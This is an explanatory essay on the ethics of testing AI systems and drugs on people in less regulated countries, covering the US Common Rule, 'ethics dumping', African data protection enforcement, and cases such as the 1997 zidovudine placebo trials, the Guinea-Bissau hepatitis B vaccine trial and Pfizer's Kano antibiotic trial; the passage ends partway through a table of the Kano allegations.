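# The ethics of AI experiments on people in less regulated countries

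## AI experiments on people and why the country matters

Before selling an artificial intelligence (AI) system, companies try unfinished versions on ordinary users, collect images of faces, voice recordings and medical records, and pay workers to tag or filter the data it learns from. Some of this happens far from the companies' home countries, in places where research review, privacy law or labour law protects people less. The ethical dispute is about what the companies owe those people. Most of its vocabulary comes from medicine, where a study's sponsor is the company, agency or foundation that starts or pays for it, and the host country is where the participants live. The sponsor is often based in a rich country, while the host country is often poor.

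Testing abroad is not wrong in itself, and there is a strong case for it with medical AI. A model trained on patients in rich countries may give bad advice about patients elsewhere, because the two groups differ in genetics and medical history. Rosamond Rhodes, a bioethicist in New York, makes this point in the Fogarty International Center's *The Ethical Use of AI Tools in Global Health Research* (2026). Without trials in Kenya or India, clinics there would have to choose between using no AI tools and using tools untested on their patients. The argument is therefore mostly about who reviews the test, what people know when they agree to it, and what happens if it goes wrong.

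### What counts as research on people

The Common Rule is the regulation that US federal agencies share for protecting people in research. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives a usable definition of research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation count if they have that aim.

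A living person becomes a human subject when an investigator intervenes or interacts with them and studies the resulting information. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research purposes. A person also becomes a human subject when an investigator obtains or analyses private information that identifies them, such as a medical record, even if the two never meet. Training a model on named patients' files can therefore be human-subject research if the aim is to produce general knowledge.

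The label matters because two protections come with it. One is review by an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US. It has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution, and members with a conflict of interest take no part in the review. The committee can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can halt it later if participants suffer serious unexpected harm. Before approving a study, it must find that the researchers have kept risks low, that the expected benefits and knowledge justify the remaining risk, and that the choice of participants is fair. The study needs extra safeguards if participants are open to pressure because they are poor or have had little schooling, which could be true of a large share of the people whom foreign sponsors enrol in poorer countries.

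The other protection is informed consent. Researchers must tell people, in language they understand, that this is research, what it is for, how long it lasts, what the foreseeable risks are and whom to contact if something goes wrong. People may refuse, or leave later, without penalty. The rule also allows broad consent, which is a single agreement given in advance. Broad consent covers only storing identifiable data or biological samples and reusing them in later research, not trying a new tool on someone.

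The Common Rule binds only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It still applies when that research takes place overseas, although an agency head may accept the host country's procedures if they protect people at least as well. If an AI company pays for its own study and no federal agency regulates it, the rule doesn't apply, whether the study takes place in Ohio or Nairobi.

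### The same risks without the label

Quality improvement is the hardest to classify of the activities that can fall outside the federal definition of research. In an example from HHS guidance, a group of hospitals adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, then reads patients' charts to see whether errors fell. The federal rules don't require ethics committee review or consent for this. If the intervention is untested and the project also collects outcomes to establish scientific evidence that it works, the project may be research. An intention to publish doesn't determine whether a project is research.

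A clinic chain that introduces an AI adviser and checks its patient charts afterwards could call this either research or quality improvement. The important word in the hospital example is "known". Nobody knows in advance that a new AI tool reduces errors, so a developer who calls its first use quality improvement has a weak case. This problem arises in practice in the two studies of AI advice for clinicians in Nairobi, discussed later.

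Product testing escapes ethics review for a different reason. Suppose a company gives half the users of a chat assistant in one country a more flattering version and measures how much longer they stay. The company has deliberately changed people's surroundings and recorded the effect, which looks a lot like an experiment. But it is trying to learn which version to release, and it can say that this is not general knowledge. A university psychologist who ran the same comparison on a federal grant, without telling the users, would ordinarily need an ethics committee to review it first, even though the risk to users is the same.

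Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* reports that workers in Kenya labelled traumatic material for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for as little as $1.32 an hour. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco company. The Common Rule protects people about whom an investigator gathers information, whereas labellers produce information about texts or pictures. Nobody was studying the workers, so research ethics did not formally apply, however distressing the work was.

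All of these activities are subject to law, which may include consumer, privacy and labour law. But usually no independent body weighs the risk before the activity starts, and the company judges the risk of its own project.

### Where the term "ethics dumping" comes from

Critics often call the export of risky research "ethics dumping". The phrase comes from a European Commission call for research proposals, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, which defined it as the export of "research practices that would not be accepted in Europe on ethical grounds". The Commission published the call on 11 December 2013 as part of a larger work programme, *Science with and for Society*, and set a deadline of 2 October 2014. This is probably why some writers date the term to 2013 and others to 2014.

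The Commission offered about €2 million for a project covering both public and private research that would collect cases and draw up a code of conduct. Its motives were partly practical, as it wanted research done outside the EU to be "acceptable and exploitable" inside it and wanted a level playing field among competing researchers.

Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues (2021) later tried to define the idea more precisely in *Ethics Dumping*. Their cases had to meet three criteria. A partner from a high-income country took part in a project in a low- or middle-income country. Someone did something that the partner's home country would have prohibited, severely restricted or considered unethical. And the research harmed or exploited participants, local researchers, communities, animals or the environment. They sorted 28 such cases into six categories by what the foreign researchers had done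 wrong. Double standards were only one of the six categories. The others were patronizing conduct, unfair sharing of benefits and burdens, cultural insensitivity, lack of diligence and lack of transparency. They had selected cases that looked like ethics dumping, so the collection is useful for recognising the practice but doesn't show how common it is.

Other writers have applied the term to AI and broadened its meaning. *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa* applies it to technology companies that collect health data in developing countries to avoid stricter rules at home, and to OpenAI's outsourcing of data labelling. In *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, Bélisle-Pipon and Victor (2024) use it more broadly, for any practice by which developers, institutions or regulators shift ethical responsibility onto users who are poorly placed to take it on. One of their examples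 is OpenAI's decision not to watermark ChatGPT's text, which left everyone else to work out who had used it.

That complaint may be fair, but the wider meaning loses the most useful part of the original, the comparison with the sponsor's own country. The Commission's definition provides a fairly definite test, which is whether an ethics committee there would have refused the experiment. If an AI company could lawfully run the same product test on its own citizens without a committee's review, running it abroad is not ethics dumping in the strict sense, even if it does serious damage. In that case, the home country's rules are also at fault.

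There is some evidence, though thin, that sponsors respond to differences in law. *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* found that clinical trials moved towards countries with fewer data protections after the stricter laws took effect, though it cannot prove that the laws caused the move. Some of the trials went to wealthy places such as Hong Kong, so the paper suggests that ethics dumping need not involve a poor country.

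### What "less regulated" can mean

People use the phrase "less regulated country" for four rather different situations, and recent African experience has examples of each.

In the simplest case, no law exists. For personal data, this is now unusual in Africa. In April 2026, CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa*, a tracker from Strathmore University in Kenya, counted 44 of the continent's 54 countries with data protection laws and seven with no general law. Another count from that month, reported in WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026), found 45 laws. Djibouti, the Gambia and Burundi passed theirs between June 2025 and January 2026, according to Techeconomy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws*.

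More often, a law exists but the state enforces it rarely or not at all. CIPIT found working data protection authorities in 37 countries. In TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*, Mercy King'Ori, who leads the Future of Privacy Forum's African office, attributes weak enforcement to a lack of capacity among newly created regulators. This is changing. In July 2025, Nigeria's regulator fined the broadcaster MultiChoice about $500,000 for unlawful data transfers and intrusive processing, and a Ugandan court jailed a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent. Neither penalty was against an AI developer.

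Research review has the same weakness. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), Haule, Mloka and Aboud interviewed 25 members and staff of ten Tanzanian health research ethics committees. Tanzania has 17 registered committees, and fewer than ten consistently work at full capacity. One head of a committee secretariat said that staff could check whether the forms were complete but could not assess whether an algorithm was fair. Another called monitoring AI research after approval "nearly impossible with current resources". The interviews, from 2023 and 2024, record insiders' perceptions, so they cannot show how many bad studies went undetected. But they show that a sponsor can hold a valid approval from a committee that could not judge the riskiest part of the project.

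In other cases, officials enforce the law, but it doesn't cover the activity. Data protection law applies to AI developers through their use of personal data, so it can govern a scan of someone's eye but does little for a labeller whose job causes nightmares. Several governments are extending these laws to cover more uses of AI. TechCabal reports that Angola is revising its 2011 act to cover automated decisions and credit scoring. A separate AI bill reached Kenya's Senate in February 2026.

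Many African governments have published or drafted national AI strategies, but a strategy only states what a government hopes to do. It gives an injured user or worker no grounds to sue. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) scored twenty countries on twelve points and found that more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a monitoring system. Zimbabwe has since adopted a strategy, while South Africa and Uganda were still preparing theirs in April 2026, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*. The African Union's 2024 strategy does not mention the working conditions of data labellers, as Just Security points out.

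The last situation, in which a state could enforce a law that covers the activity but has reasons not to, is the hardest to prove. Kenya's government has viewed outsourced AI work as "investors creating jobs for youths", according to Just Security, and Nigeria developed its AI strategy in a workshop with Meta, Microsoft and Google, companies that its data protection law is supposed to bind. A state may also want the data for itself. In IAPP's *Evaluating African nations' comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation*, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now names legal exemptions and regulators' lack of independence as the two main obstacles to enforcement, and cites a 2020 Kenyan act on the powers of the security services. But these interests are not evidence that a government acted on them, and the Just Security essay is an argument by critics of these strategies. Showing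 that a state held back on purpose would require a particular decision and some indication of why officials made it.

The differences matter because each situation needs a different remedy. A regulator without staff needs money, and another statute will not help it. A government that benefits from weak oversight is unlikely to correct itself, so pressure has to come from its courts or from the sponsor's home country. Rich countries also have gaps in coverage, including a very large one in the US Common Rule.

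### Three questions for every case

People may consent to the collection of their data but not to its later use in training, or to a medical visit but not to the use of software that advises the clinician. An offer of payment can also be so attractive that it distorts a person's judgment of the risk, which ethicists call undue inducement. Vina Vaswani, an ethicist interviewed by the Fogarty International Center, notes that doctors and investigators may be unable to explain to participants why an AI system produced a given answer.

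One case that Schroeder and colleagues collected dates from 1995, when a US university team took blood samples from tens of thousands of poor Chinese villagers. A drug company that helped to pay for the project obtained the genetic information and attracted investments worth millions of dollars. The villagers got a free meal and at most three dollars each. Benefit-sharing means giving the people who bear a study's burdens a fair part of what it yields. The Common Rule's criteria for approval don't require it, so a US ethics committee can approve a study that leaves its participants with almost nothing.

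It can be unclear who is responsible when an AI experiment harms someone. The Common Rule forbids consent forms that release a sponsor from liability for negligence. For studies above minimal risk, it also requires researchers to explain whether any compensation is available, but this does not oblige them to pay any. AI projects tend to involve more parties than drug trials do. The developer may be in one country and a contractor or clinic in another, and it is possible that none of them foresaw the software's errors. Each can blame another, and an injured person may have to find out which of them a local court has jurisdiction over.

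## Placebo trials of HIV drugs and what foreign sponsors owe participants

A 1997 dispute over trials of a drug for pregnant women with HIV shaped much of the later argument about foreign sponsors in poor countries. US government agencies were paying for trials in Africa and Thailand in which some women received a placebo, although doctors in the US already had an effective treatment. Without the trials, the women in the placebo groups would probably have had no treatment either, and people still disagree about whether that excuses the sponsors. A company that tests an AI adviser in a clinic with too few doctors can likewise argue that the patients had nothing better before.

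### The zidovudine trials

A mother with HIV can pass the virus to her baby during pregnancy, birth or breastfeeding. In 1994 a trial in the US and France, ACTG 076, showed that the drug zidovudine (AZT) prevents many of these infections. *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the regimen. Women took the drug by mouth five times a day, starting between weeks 14 and 34 of pregnancy, and received it through a drip during labour. Their babies then took it for six weeks. About 8% of the babies in the treated group caught HIV, against about 25% in the placebo group.

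Most infected babies were born in places that could not use this regimen, which cost more than $800 for each mother and baby. In an editorial in the same 1997 journal issue as Angell's *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Msamanga and Fawzi put average yearly health spending in sub-Saharan Africa at $11 per person, and at less than $4 in several countries. Many women there first saw a midwife late in pregnancy, and few clinics could run a drip throughout labour. Mothers also usually breastfed, unlike the women in ACTG 076. Researchers therefore wanted to test a short course of pills, taken only in the last weeks of pregnancy and during labour.

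Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, doctors at a US consumer group, counted 16 trials in developing countries that tested ways to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Some tested vitamins or other measures instead of zidovudine. In 15 of the 16, some or all of the women would get no antiretroviral drug. At least nine of the trials received money from the US government, five from other governments and one from the UN's AIDS programme, according to *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998), a review in an Australian medical journal.

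The first clear result came from Bangkok, where the CDC and Thailand's health ministry enrolled 397 women, none of whom breastfed. Half took zidovudine twice a day from week 36 of pregnancy and more often during labour, while the others took a placebo. Of the 392 babies tested, 18 in the zidovudine group and 37 in the placebo group had HIV. The estimated risks of transmission were 9.4% and 18.9%, so the short course cut the risk by half, though the margin of error put the reduction anywhere from 15% to 71%. The CDC announced the result in February 1998, in *Short-Course Regimen of AZT Proven Effective in Reducing Perinatal HIV Transmission*, and researchers running trials in Côte d'Ivoire and Burkina Faso stopped giving women a placebo. In the Côte d'Ivoire trial, where mothers breastfed, the reduction was smaller, at 37% after three months.

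### The charge and the defence

Lurie and Wolfe set out their objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997, before the Bangkok result. Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, supported them in the same issue. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. ACTG 076 had already proved that zidovudine greatly reduces transmission.
2. Researchers owe everyone in a trial, including the comparison group, the best treatment known. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, contained this rule at the time.
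3. The duty is the same wherever participants live. Women in the host countries went without zidovudine because of its price, and no doctor there had judged it useless.
4. Researchers could have learned what they needed by comparing the short course with the full regimen.
5. The placebo groups were therefore wrong, because the researchers let babies catch HIV whom they could have protected.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the CDC, replied in the same journal two weeks later. Their article, *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*, defended the trials that their own agencies were funding:

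1. Women at the trial sites ordinarily got no drug to protect their babies, so joining the placebo group cost them nothing.
2. The full regimen was too expensive and too hard to deliver there, and this was unlikely to change soon.
3. Health ministries needed to know whether the short course was safe and better than nothing among their own patients, and by how much.
4. A comparison with placebo answers that question clearly, quickly and with fewer women. If the short course proved somewhat weaker than the full regimen, comparing those two might not show whether it was better than no treatment.
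5. Host-country scientists and ethics committees had examined the trials and approved them.
6. The placebo groups were therefore justified.

Both sides accepted the results of ACTG 076 but disagreed about the standard of care, meaning the treatment that researchers owe a study's comparison group. Lurie, Wolfe and Angell thought it was the best treatment known anywhere, while Varmus and Satcher thought it could be whatever patients in the host country ordinarily received.

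They also disagreed about whether a trial without placebo could have worked. Later evidence came from Thailand, where Marc Lallemant, a French researcher working with Harvard University, ran a trial without a placebo group although the NIH had pressed him to include one. His team compared longer and shorter zidovudine regimens in 1,437 women. They dropped the shortest regimen early, when 10.5% of babies in that group had caught HIV, compared with 4.1% in the group on the longest. Thailand got a usable answer without leaving any group untreated. But the trial needed more than three times as many women as the CDC's and reported in 2000, two years after the CDC's. It also depended on hospitals that could deliver the longer regimen, which many African sites could not have done.

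About 500,000 babies caught HIV from their mothers each year, so a two-year delay was serious if governments would act on the earlier result. Public Citizen, the group Lurie and Wolfe worked for, later argued that governments had not done so. It blamed most of the avoidable infections on the failure of host governments and sponsoring countries to introduce short courses sooner, and thought differences in study design mattered much less.

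### The best treatment known or the best available locally

Angell based her position on equipoise, the condition that researchers have no good reason to think one of the treatments they are comparing is better. She applied it to a placebo trial in Uganda, published in the same issue of her journal, that tested whether drugs could prevent tuberculosis in adults with HIV. She thought the placebo group might be defensible because experts had doubted that the drugs would work in these patients. She rejected the defence that Ugandans ordinarily received no preventive drugs. She also did not think that the participants' consent and the approval of committees in both countries settled the matter.

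Her rule is attractive because it gives a Ugandan the same claim on a researcher as an American. Applied strictly, though, it also raises a problem for the trial that Lurie and Wolfe preferred, which would compare a short course with the full regimen. The women on the short course would also get less than the best known treatment. Lurie and Wolfe could answer that some of the ACTG 076 data suggested shorter treatment might work about as well, so there was real doubt that the full regimen was better. That is a fair answer for zidovudine in 1997. But a cheaper version of a treatment is often very likely to be a little worse and still worth testing, because it can reach far more people. A rule that guarantees every participant the best treatment would forbid such trials, even though poor countries need them most.

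Angell also argued that people everywhere probably respond similarly to the same treatment, so a poor country rarely needs to start the research from scratch. The weaker result among breastfeeding women in Côte d'Ivoire is a reason not to rely on that assumption. Their babies could still catch HIV after birth, when the short course was over.

A more serious problem with the local standard of care is that it would go a long way towards excusing the Tuskegee study, to which Angell compared the zidovudine trials. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African-American men with untreated syphilis. Researchers deceived the men and continued the study long after penicillin had become available. Their defenders said that the men would probably not have received treatment anyway. The comparison is unfair in some respects, since the zidovudine researchers asked for consent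 and were looking for a treatment that women like their participants could use. Still, a defence of the zidovudine trials needs more than the claim that participants would have gone untreated anyway.

"Local standard" is also ambiguous, as the philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2000. It can mean the care people in a place actually get, or the care they should get there according to medical knowledge. Zidovudine was missing from Thai and African clinics largely because of its price, not for medical reasons. If the first meaning sets the standard, a drug company can charge more than a country can afford and then cite the lack of treatment there to justify using a placebo.

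By the local standard, a trial that Discovery Laboratories, a US company, proposed in 2001 was as acceptable as the zidovudine trials. The company planned to test a drug called Surfaxin on premature babies in Latin America who had trouble breathing, and to give half of them a placebo. Effective drugs of the same type were already on sale, but the hospitals could not afford them, so the babies would ordinarily have received nothing. The company mainly wanted to sell Surfaxin in rich countries. It dropped the placebo after protests in the US.

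African health ministries needed to know whether a cheap course of zidovudine worked, whereas Bolivian hospitals had little use for another expensive drug. This difference suggests a middle position, that researchers may give a comparison group less than the best treatment if the host country needs the answer and no design with better care could realistically provide it. The African trials have a reasonable case by this standard. The Bangkok trial has a weaker one because Lallemant's trial, also in Thailand, did not use a placebo.

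### Exploitation that benefits both sides

A trial can leave everyone in it better off and still be unfair. In his book *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that one person exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them, which doesn't require harm or deception. Suppose a driver is stuck in a snowstorm and the only tow truck for miles charges ten times the usual price. The driver knows the price, agrees to it and is better off than without the tow. Many people would still say that the truck's owner exploited the driver. The wrong is in how the two divide the gain. An exploitative offer is usually too small, so the worry is nearly the opposite of undue inducement, in which an offer is so large that it distorts a person's judgment. Undue inducement comes up later with payments for iris scans in Kenya.

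A woman who joined the Bangkok trial had an even chance of receiving the drug, with a 9.4% risk of passing on HIV, or a placebo, with an 18.9% risk. Her average risk was about 14%. If she would otherwise have gone untreated, her risk outside the trial was probably close to 19%, so she gained by joining even though she might receive the placebo. The sponsors gained too, and critics can still ask whether her share of the benefits was large enough.

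Wertheimer then raised a difficulty for anyone who condemns such deals. A sponsor is usually free not to run a study in a poor country. According to what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, a sponsor that does run one cannot have acted worse than a sponsor that stayed away, as long as the participants agree and end up better off. The claim is uncomfortable for critics of research abroad, because they tend to attack the company that ran a stingy trial in Malawi and ignore the many that never offered Malawians anything.

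Critics have tried to show that an act can be wrong even though it is better for everyone than a permissible alternative. Joe Horton (2017) imagines two children about to die in a collapsing building. A passer-by could save one or both, but would lose both arms either way. The passer-by may refuse to go in, but it would be wrong to go in and save only one child, since saving both would require no further sacrifice. Similarly, a sponsor might be free not to run a trial abroad, but not free to run an unfair one once it has decided to come. The comparison works best when treating participants fairly adds little to the cost of a study. If it would double the cost, the sponsor is less like a rescuer who leaves a child behind for no reason.

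In a reply focused on clinical research, Erik Malmqvist (2017) argues that exploiting people can be worse than neglecting them when their poverty results from injustice, because the sponsor then profits from that injustice. His argument depends on showing that the poverty is unjust, and it won't cover every case.

Wertheimer also took seriously the practical objection that a ban can help the people whose choices it restricts, because sponsors forbidden to offer a bad deal may offer a better one instead of leaving. Whether they do depends on how easily they can go elsewhere. The non-worseness claim also assumes that the sponsor has a right to walk away, which isn't always true. A government health agency or the company that sets a drug's price may already owe these patients some help. If so, showing that a trial is better than nothing isn't enough to justify it.

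### How to divide what a study yields

International guidelines of the 1990s said that, before a trial starts, the sponsor should promise to make any product the trial proves effective "reasonably available" to people in the host country afterwards. This form of benefit-sharing is appealing because it prevents a company from testing a drug on people who will never be able to buy it. From 2000, Thailand used the zidovudine findings in a national programme to prevent mother-to-child transmission of HIV.

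A group of researchers and ethicists, many of them African, criticised the reasonable availability rule after a conference in Malawi in 2001. Their papers, *Fair Benefits for Research in Developing Countries* (2002) and *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries* (2004), pointed out that many studies never produce a product. An early safety trial or a survey of how a disease spreads, for example, may leave nothing to make available to the host. They also argued that exploitation depends on how much each side gets, while the rule specifies only what kind of benefit the host should get.

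One of their examples was a hepatitis A vaccine that the US Army, a drug company and Thailand's health ministry tested on about 40,000 Thai children in the early 1990s. Nobody guaranteed that Thailand would be able to afford the vaccine later, and its main buyers were likely to be travellers and soldiers. But the children received protection against both hepatitis A and hepatitis B, and the area gained better health services. Their alternative, "fair benefits", counts those gains as well. Under this approach, the host community can agree to any mix of benefits during or after the study, including clinics, training or money. The community must be a genuine partner and free to refuse, and a public record of earlier agreements should help it judge the offer.

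Suppose a company would save $6 million on a study by running it abroad, and the study would cost the host country $1 million in clinic time and inconvenience to participants. Moving the study would create a joint gain of $5 million, and any payment from the company to the host country between $1 million and $6 million would leave both better off.

| Arrangement | Cost to sponsor | Worth to host | Sponsor's net gain | Host's net gain |
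|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | $1.2m | $1.2m | $4.8m | $0.2m |
| Payment that splits the gain equally | $3.5m | $3.5m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| Supply of the tested product, for a disease common in the host country | $2m | $8m | $4m | $7m |
| Supply of the tested product, for a disease rare in the host country | $2m | $0.5m | $4m | −$0.5m |
| A new clinic | $2m | $3m | $4m | $2m |

The host gains from the small payment and may well agree to it, but the sponsor takes 96% of the joint gain. Supplying the product is an excellent deal for a country that needs it, but the sponsor can keep its promise in full and still leave people worse off if their country doesn't need the product. This is likely with some AI projects. If a company records voices in a village to improve software for customers elsewhere, it gives the villagers little by promising to sell them the software too. Fair benefits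 handles that case better because the villagers could ask for the clinic instead.

It doesn't tell them how much to ask for, however. London and Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that letting communities negotiate could turn research into an auction. If ten countries could host the study equally well, each has a reason to accept slightly less than the others, and the payment falls towards the $1 million that merely covers the burden. Publishing earlier agreements might speed up the fall by showing sponsors how little others accepted. Wertheimer's test of a fair price has the same problem, because he suggested asking what the parties would have agreed to in a competitive market. That works well for the tow truck, but when many poor countries compete for one rich sponsor, the competitive price leaves the host with almost nothing.

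Reasonable availability is a poor measure of fairness, but it gives the host country at least one claim that a rival country cannot undercut by asking for less. The fair benefits approach covers more kinds of study, though it probably needs a minimum share of benefits that no community can give up. The Hastings Center's *Research in Resource-Poor Countries* lists access to more participants and lighter regulation among the reasons sponsors go to poorer countries, so a sponsor often has savings to share. The present rules on access after a trial, including those in the Declaration of Helsinki, come later.

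### Unscreened women in India

The dispute over comparison groups arose again in India, on a much larger scale. From the late 1990s, researchers there ran three trials of cervical cancer screening with money from the US National Cancer Institute and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. They enrolled more than 360,000 women and left about 139,000 of them unscreened for comparison. Smear tests had been routine in rich countries for decades, but India had no national screening programme and too few laboratories to read the smears, so the researchers tried cheaper methods. In one, a health worker wipes the cervix with dilute vinegar and looks for patches that turn white.

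In Mumbai, screening with vinegar every two years reduced deaths from cervical cancer by 31%. In the rural Osmanabad district, a single test for human papillomavirus, which causes the disease, cut deaths by about half, with 34 deaths in the tested group and 64 in the unscreened group.

Eric Suba, a US pathologist, counted at least 254 deaths from cervical cancer in the unscreened groups of the three trials. He argued that the researchers already knew that screening saves lives and had no need to measure how many women die without it. The researchers replied that Indian women ordinarily received no screening, and that nobody had shown that the vinegar method reduced deaths. They had also informed the comparison groups about the disease.

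If screening had worked as well for these women as it did in Mumbai, it would have prevented about 80 of the 254 deaths, and a papillomavirus test might have prevented about 125. The researchers' doubts about cheap methods were also more reasonable than Suba allowed, because in Osmanabad neither the vinegar method nor smear tests clearly reduced deaths.

The uncertainty that justifies a trial can be resolved before the trial ends, though. Results published in 2007 from the third trial, in Tamil Nadu, showed that vinegar screening had cut deaths by 35%. The Osmanabad result two years later conflicted with this finding, which gave the Mumbai researchers some reason to continue, and they did not announce their own findings until 2013. Consent was also a weakness, because a woman cannot meaningfully agree to go without a test she doesn't know exists. The US office that oversees federally funded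 research concluded that women in Mumbai had not received enough information about the screening they could get elsewhere.

### A hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau

In December 2025 the CDC awarded $1.6 million to the University of Southern Denmark for a hepatitis B vaccine trial at its Bandim Health Project, a research centre that has worked in Guinea-Bissau since 1978. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends vaccinating babies against hepatitis B at birth. Guinea-Bissau gives the first dose at six weeks, and planned to add a birth dose in 2028. The researchers wanted to enrol about 14,000 newborns and give the birth dose to half of them, chosen at random.

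EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026) describes the trial's main measure as deaths from any cause, together with first hospital admissions for infection, in the first 42 days of life. The researchers were not testing whether the vaccine prevents hepatitis B. They suspected that some vaccines have wider effects on health, good or bad, and said that no randomised trial had examined this for the birth dose.

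Bandim Health Project's *Ethical Questions About the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Trial* again appealed to the local standard of care, arguing that no child in the study would receive less than standard care in Guinea-Bissau. The centre also denied taking advantage of that lower standard. In its *Hepatitis B Birth claim corrections table*, it said it had chosen Guinea-Bissau because the country was about to introduce the birth dose and local evidence would be most useful there.

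Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) reports that Walter Kazadi Mulombo, the WHO's representative in Guinea-Bissau, called it unethical to withhold a vaccine that more than 115 countries use. The article also reports that nearly a fifth of the population has hepatitis B and that chronic infections kill up to a quarter of those who have them. According to the WHO, the birth dose prevents 70% to 95% of transmission from mother to child. A guest post on Retraction Watch, *The CDC hepatitis B study is unethical and must never be published* (2026), cited the Declaration of Helsinki to argue that journals should refuse to publish the results. Angell's journal had a similar policy in 1997.

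The case for the Guinea-Bissau trial was weaker than the case for the zidovudine trials. In the 1990s, host countries could not afford the proven treatment, and the placebo groups helped to establish whether a cheaper one worked. Guinea-Bissau had already decided to introduce the birth dose, and the trial relied on the delay before it became available. Graphic Online reports that officials are now considering moving the introduction from 2028 to early 2027, when the researchers would still have been enrolling babies.

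The researchers could answer that those years were the last chance for a randomised test, and that an unknown danger in the birth dose would matter to millions of children. The strength of this argument depends on how good the evidence for such a danger was. Earlier studies in the Gambia and Guinea-Bissau had raised a possible link with higher mortality. But other Danish scientists have accused the centre's leaders, Peter Aaby and Christine Stabell Benn, of playing down results that don't fit their theory, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (2026). The sponsor also had an interest in the answer, because evidence against the birth dose would have supported a decision by the CDC. Under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr, a long-standing vaccine sceptic, the agency had dropped its advice to vaccinate all US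 babies at birth, as TimesLIVE's *Guinea-Bissau stops vaccine study funded by Trump administration* (2026) notes.

The original design also had no placebo. In its *Response to WHO Statement* (2026), Bandim explained that the national ethics committee did not allow saline injections in newborns. So parents might have known whether their baby had received the extra vaccine, and this could have affected how readily they took the baby to hospital. If that made the result unreliable, the risk to the babies would have been even harder to justify.

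Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee approved the trial in November 2025, but the government suspended it in January 2026. The US health department insisted that the trial would go ahead, according to Scientific American's *CDC Will Continue a Controversial Vaccine Study in Africa*. In February the foreign minister, João Bernardo Vieira, ruled the trial out.

Bandim Health Project's revised *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026) added a placebo and tests of mothers for hepatitis B and HIV. Testing mothers would have identified the babies in most danger, although others could still have caught hepatitis B later from someone else. The national ethics committee approved the new version in July. The Danish university's committee gave a favourable opinion in September, and a dean approved the study on 7 October. The Danish opinion doesn't settle whether this was ethics dumping, because the committee could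 accept as its baseline that babies in Guinea-Bissau ordinarily go without the birth dose. The trial was ethics dumping if the committee would not have allowed researchers to withhold an equally useful vaccine from Danish babies.

The dean acknowledged that the study still needed the government's authorisation, as CIDRAP's *Hepatitis B vaccine study condemned as unethical wins approval from Danish university* reports. On 13 October the health minister, Quinhin Nantote, said the ministry had not authorised the trial, and six days later police searched the centre's offices and seized hepatitis B vaccines. By 22 October Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, the lead researcher, had announced that the trial would not proceed because it lacked government approval. The university said it had enrolled no participants, according to News Made Clear's *Guinea-Bissau rejects US-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*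 (2026). In early November the authorities were still investigating whether the project had complied with the country's safety standards.

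## Pfizer's antibiotic trial in Kano, consent and liability

The main dispute over Pfizer's trial in Kano, in northern Nigeria, was about consent, whereas critics of the zidovudine trials objected mainly to the placebo. During a meningitis epidemic in 1996, the US drug company tested a new antibiotic on about 200 sick children. Parents later said they had not known it was an experiment, and they spent more than a decade looking for a court that would hear their case.

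### The trial

Bacterial meningitis inflames the tissue around the brain and spinal cord. It can kill quickly or leave survivors with deafness, paralysis or brain damage. The 1996 epidemic was the worst Nigeria had recorded, with about 110,000 cases and nearly 12,000 deaths.

Pfizer was then developing trovafloxacin, which it later sold as Trovan. In a letter to Nigeria's drug regulator, the company called the epidemic "an important opportunity to demonstrate the efficacy of a potent new antibiotic". It sent three doctors from Connecticut to Kano's Infectious Disease Hospital, where they worked with Nigerian doctors and nurses. The principal investigator was a Nigerian physician, Abdulhamid Isa Dutse.

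The researchers randomly assigned children to five days of either Trovan, mostly given by mouth, or injected ceftriaxone, a proven antibiotic. But after a first ceftriaxone dose of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the doctors cut the other four daily doses to 33 milligrams per kilogram.

Five children died in the Trovan group and six in the ceftriaxone group, out of about 100 in each. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the trial could not show which drug saved more lives. Some survivors had paralysis, deafness or blindness. Their families blamed these disabilities on Trovan in the first group and on too low a dose of ceftriaxone in the second.

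The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later approved Trovan, but only for adults. In 1999 the agency sharply limited the drug's use after reports of serious reactions.

### What the families alleged and how Pfizer answered

The US Department of Justice's 2010 *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* summarises the families' allegations. Pfizer gave its fullest reply in its *Statement of Defence of 1st and 2nd Defendants*, filed in a Nigerian court in 2007.

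| Issue | The families' allegation | Pfizer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What parents knew | Nobody told them that this was a study or that it carried risks | Nigerian nurses explained the study in Hausa, the local language, and parents agreed orally |
| Other treatment | Nobody told them that Doctors Without Borders was giving a standard treatment free at the same hospital | Nurses told parents they could choose between the two |
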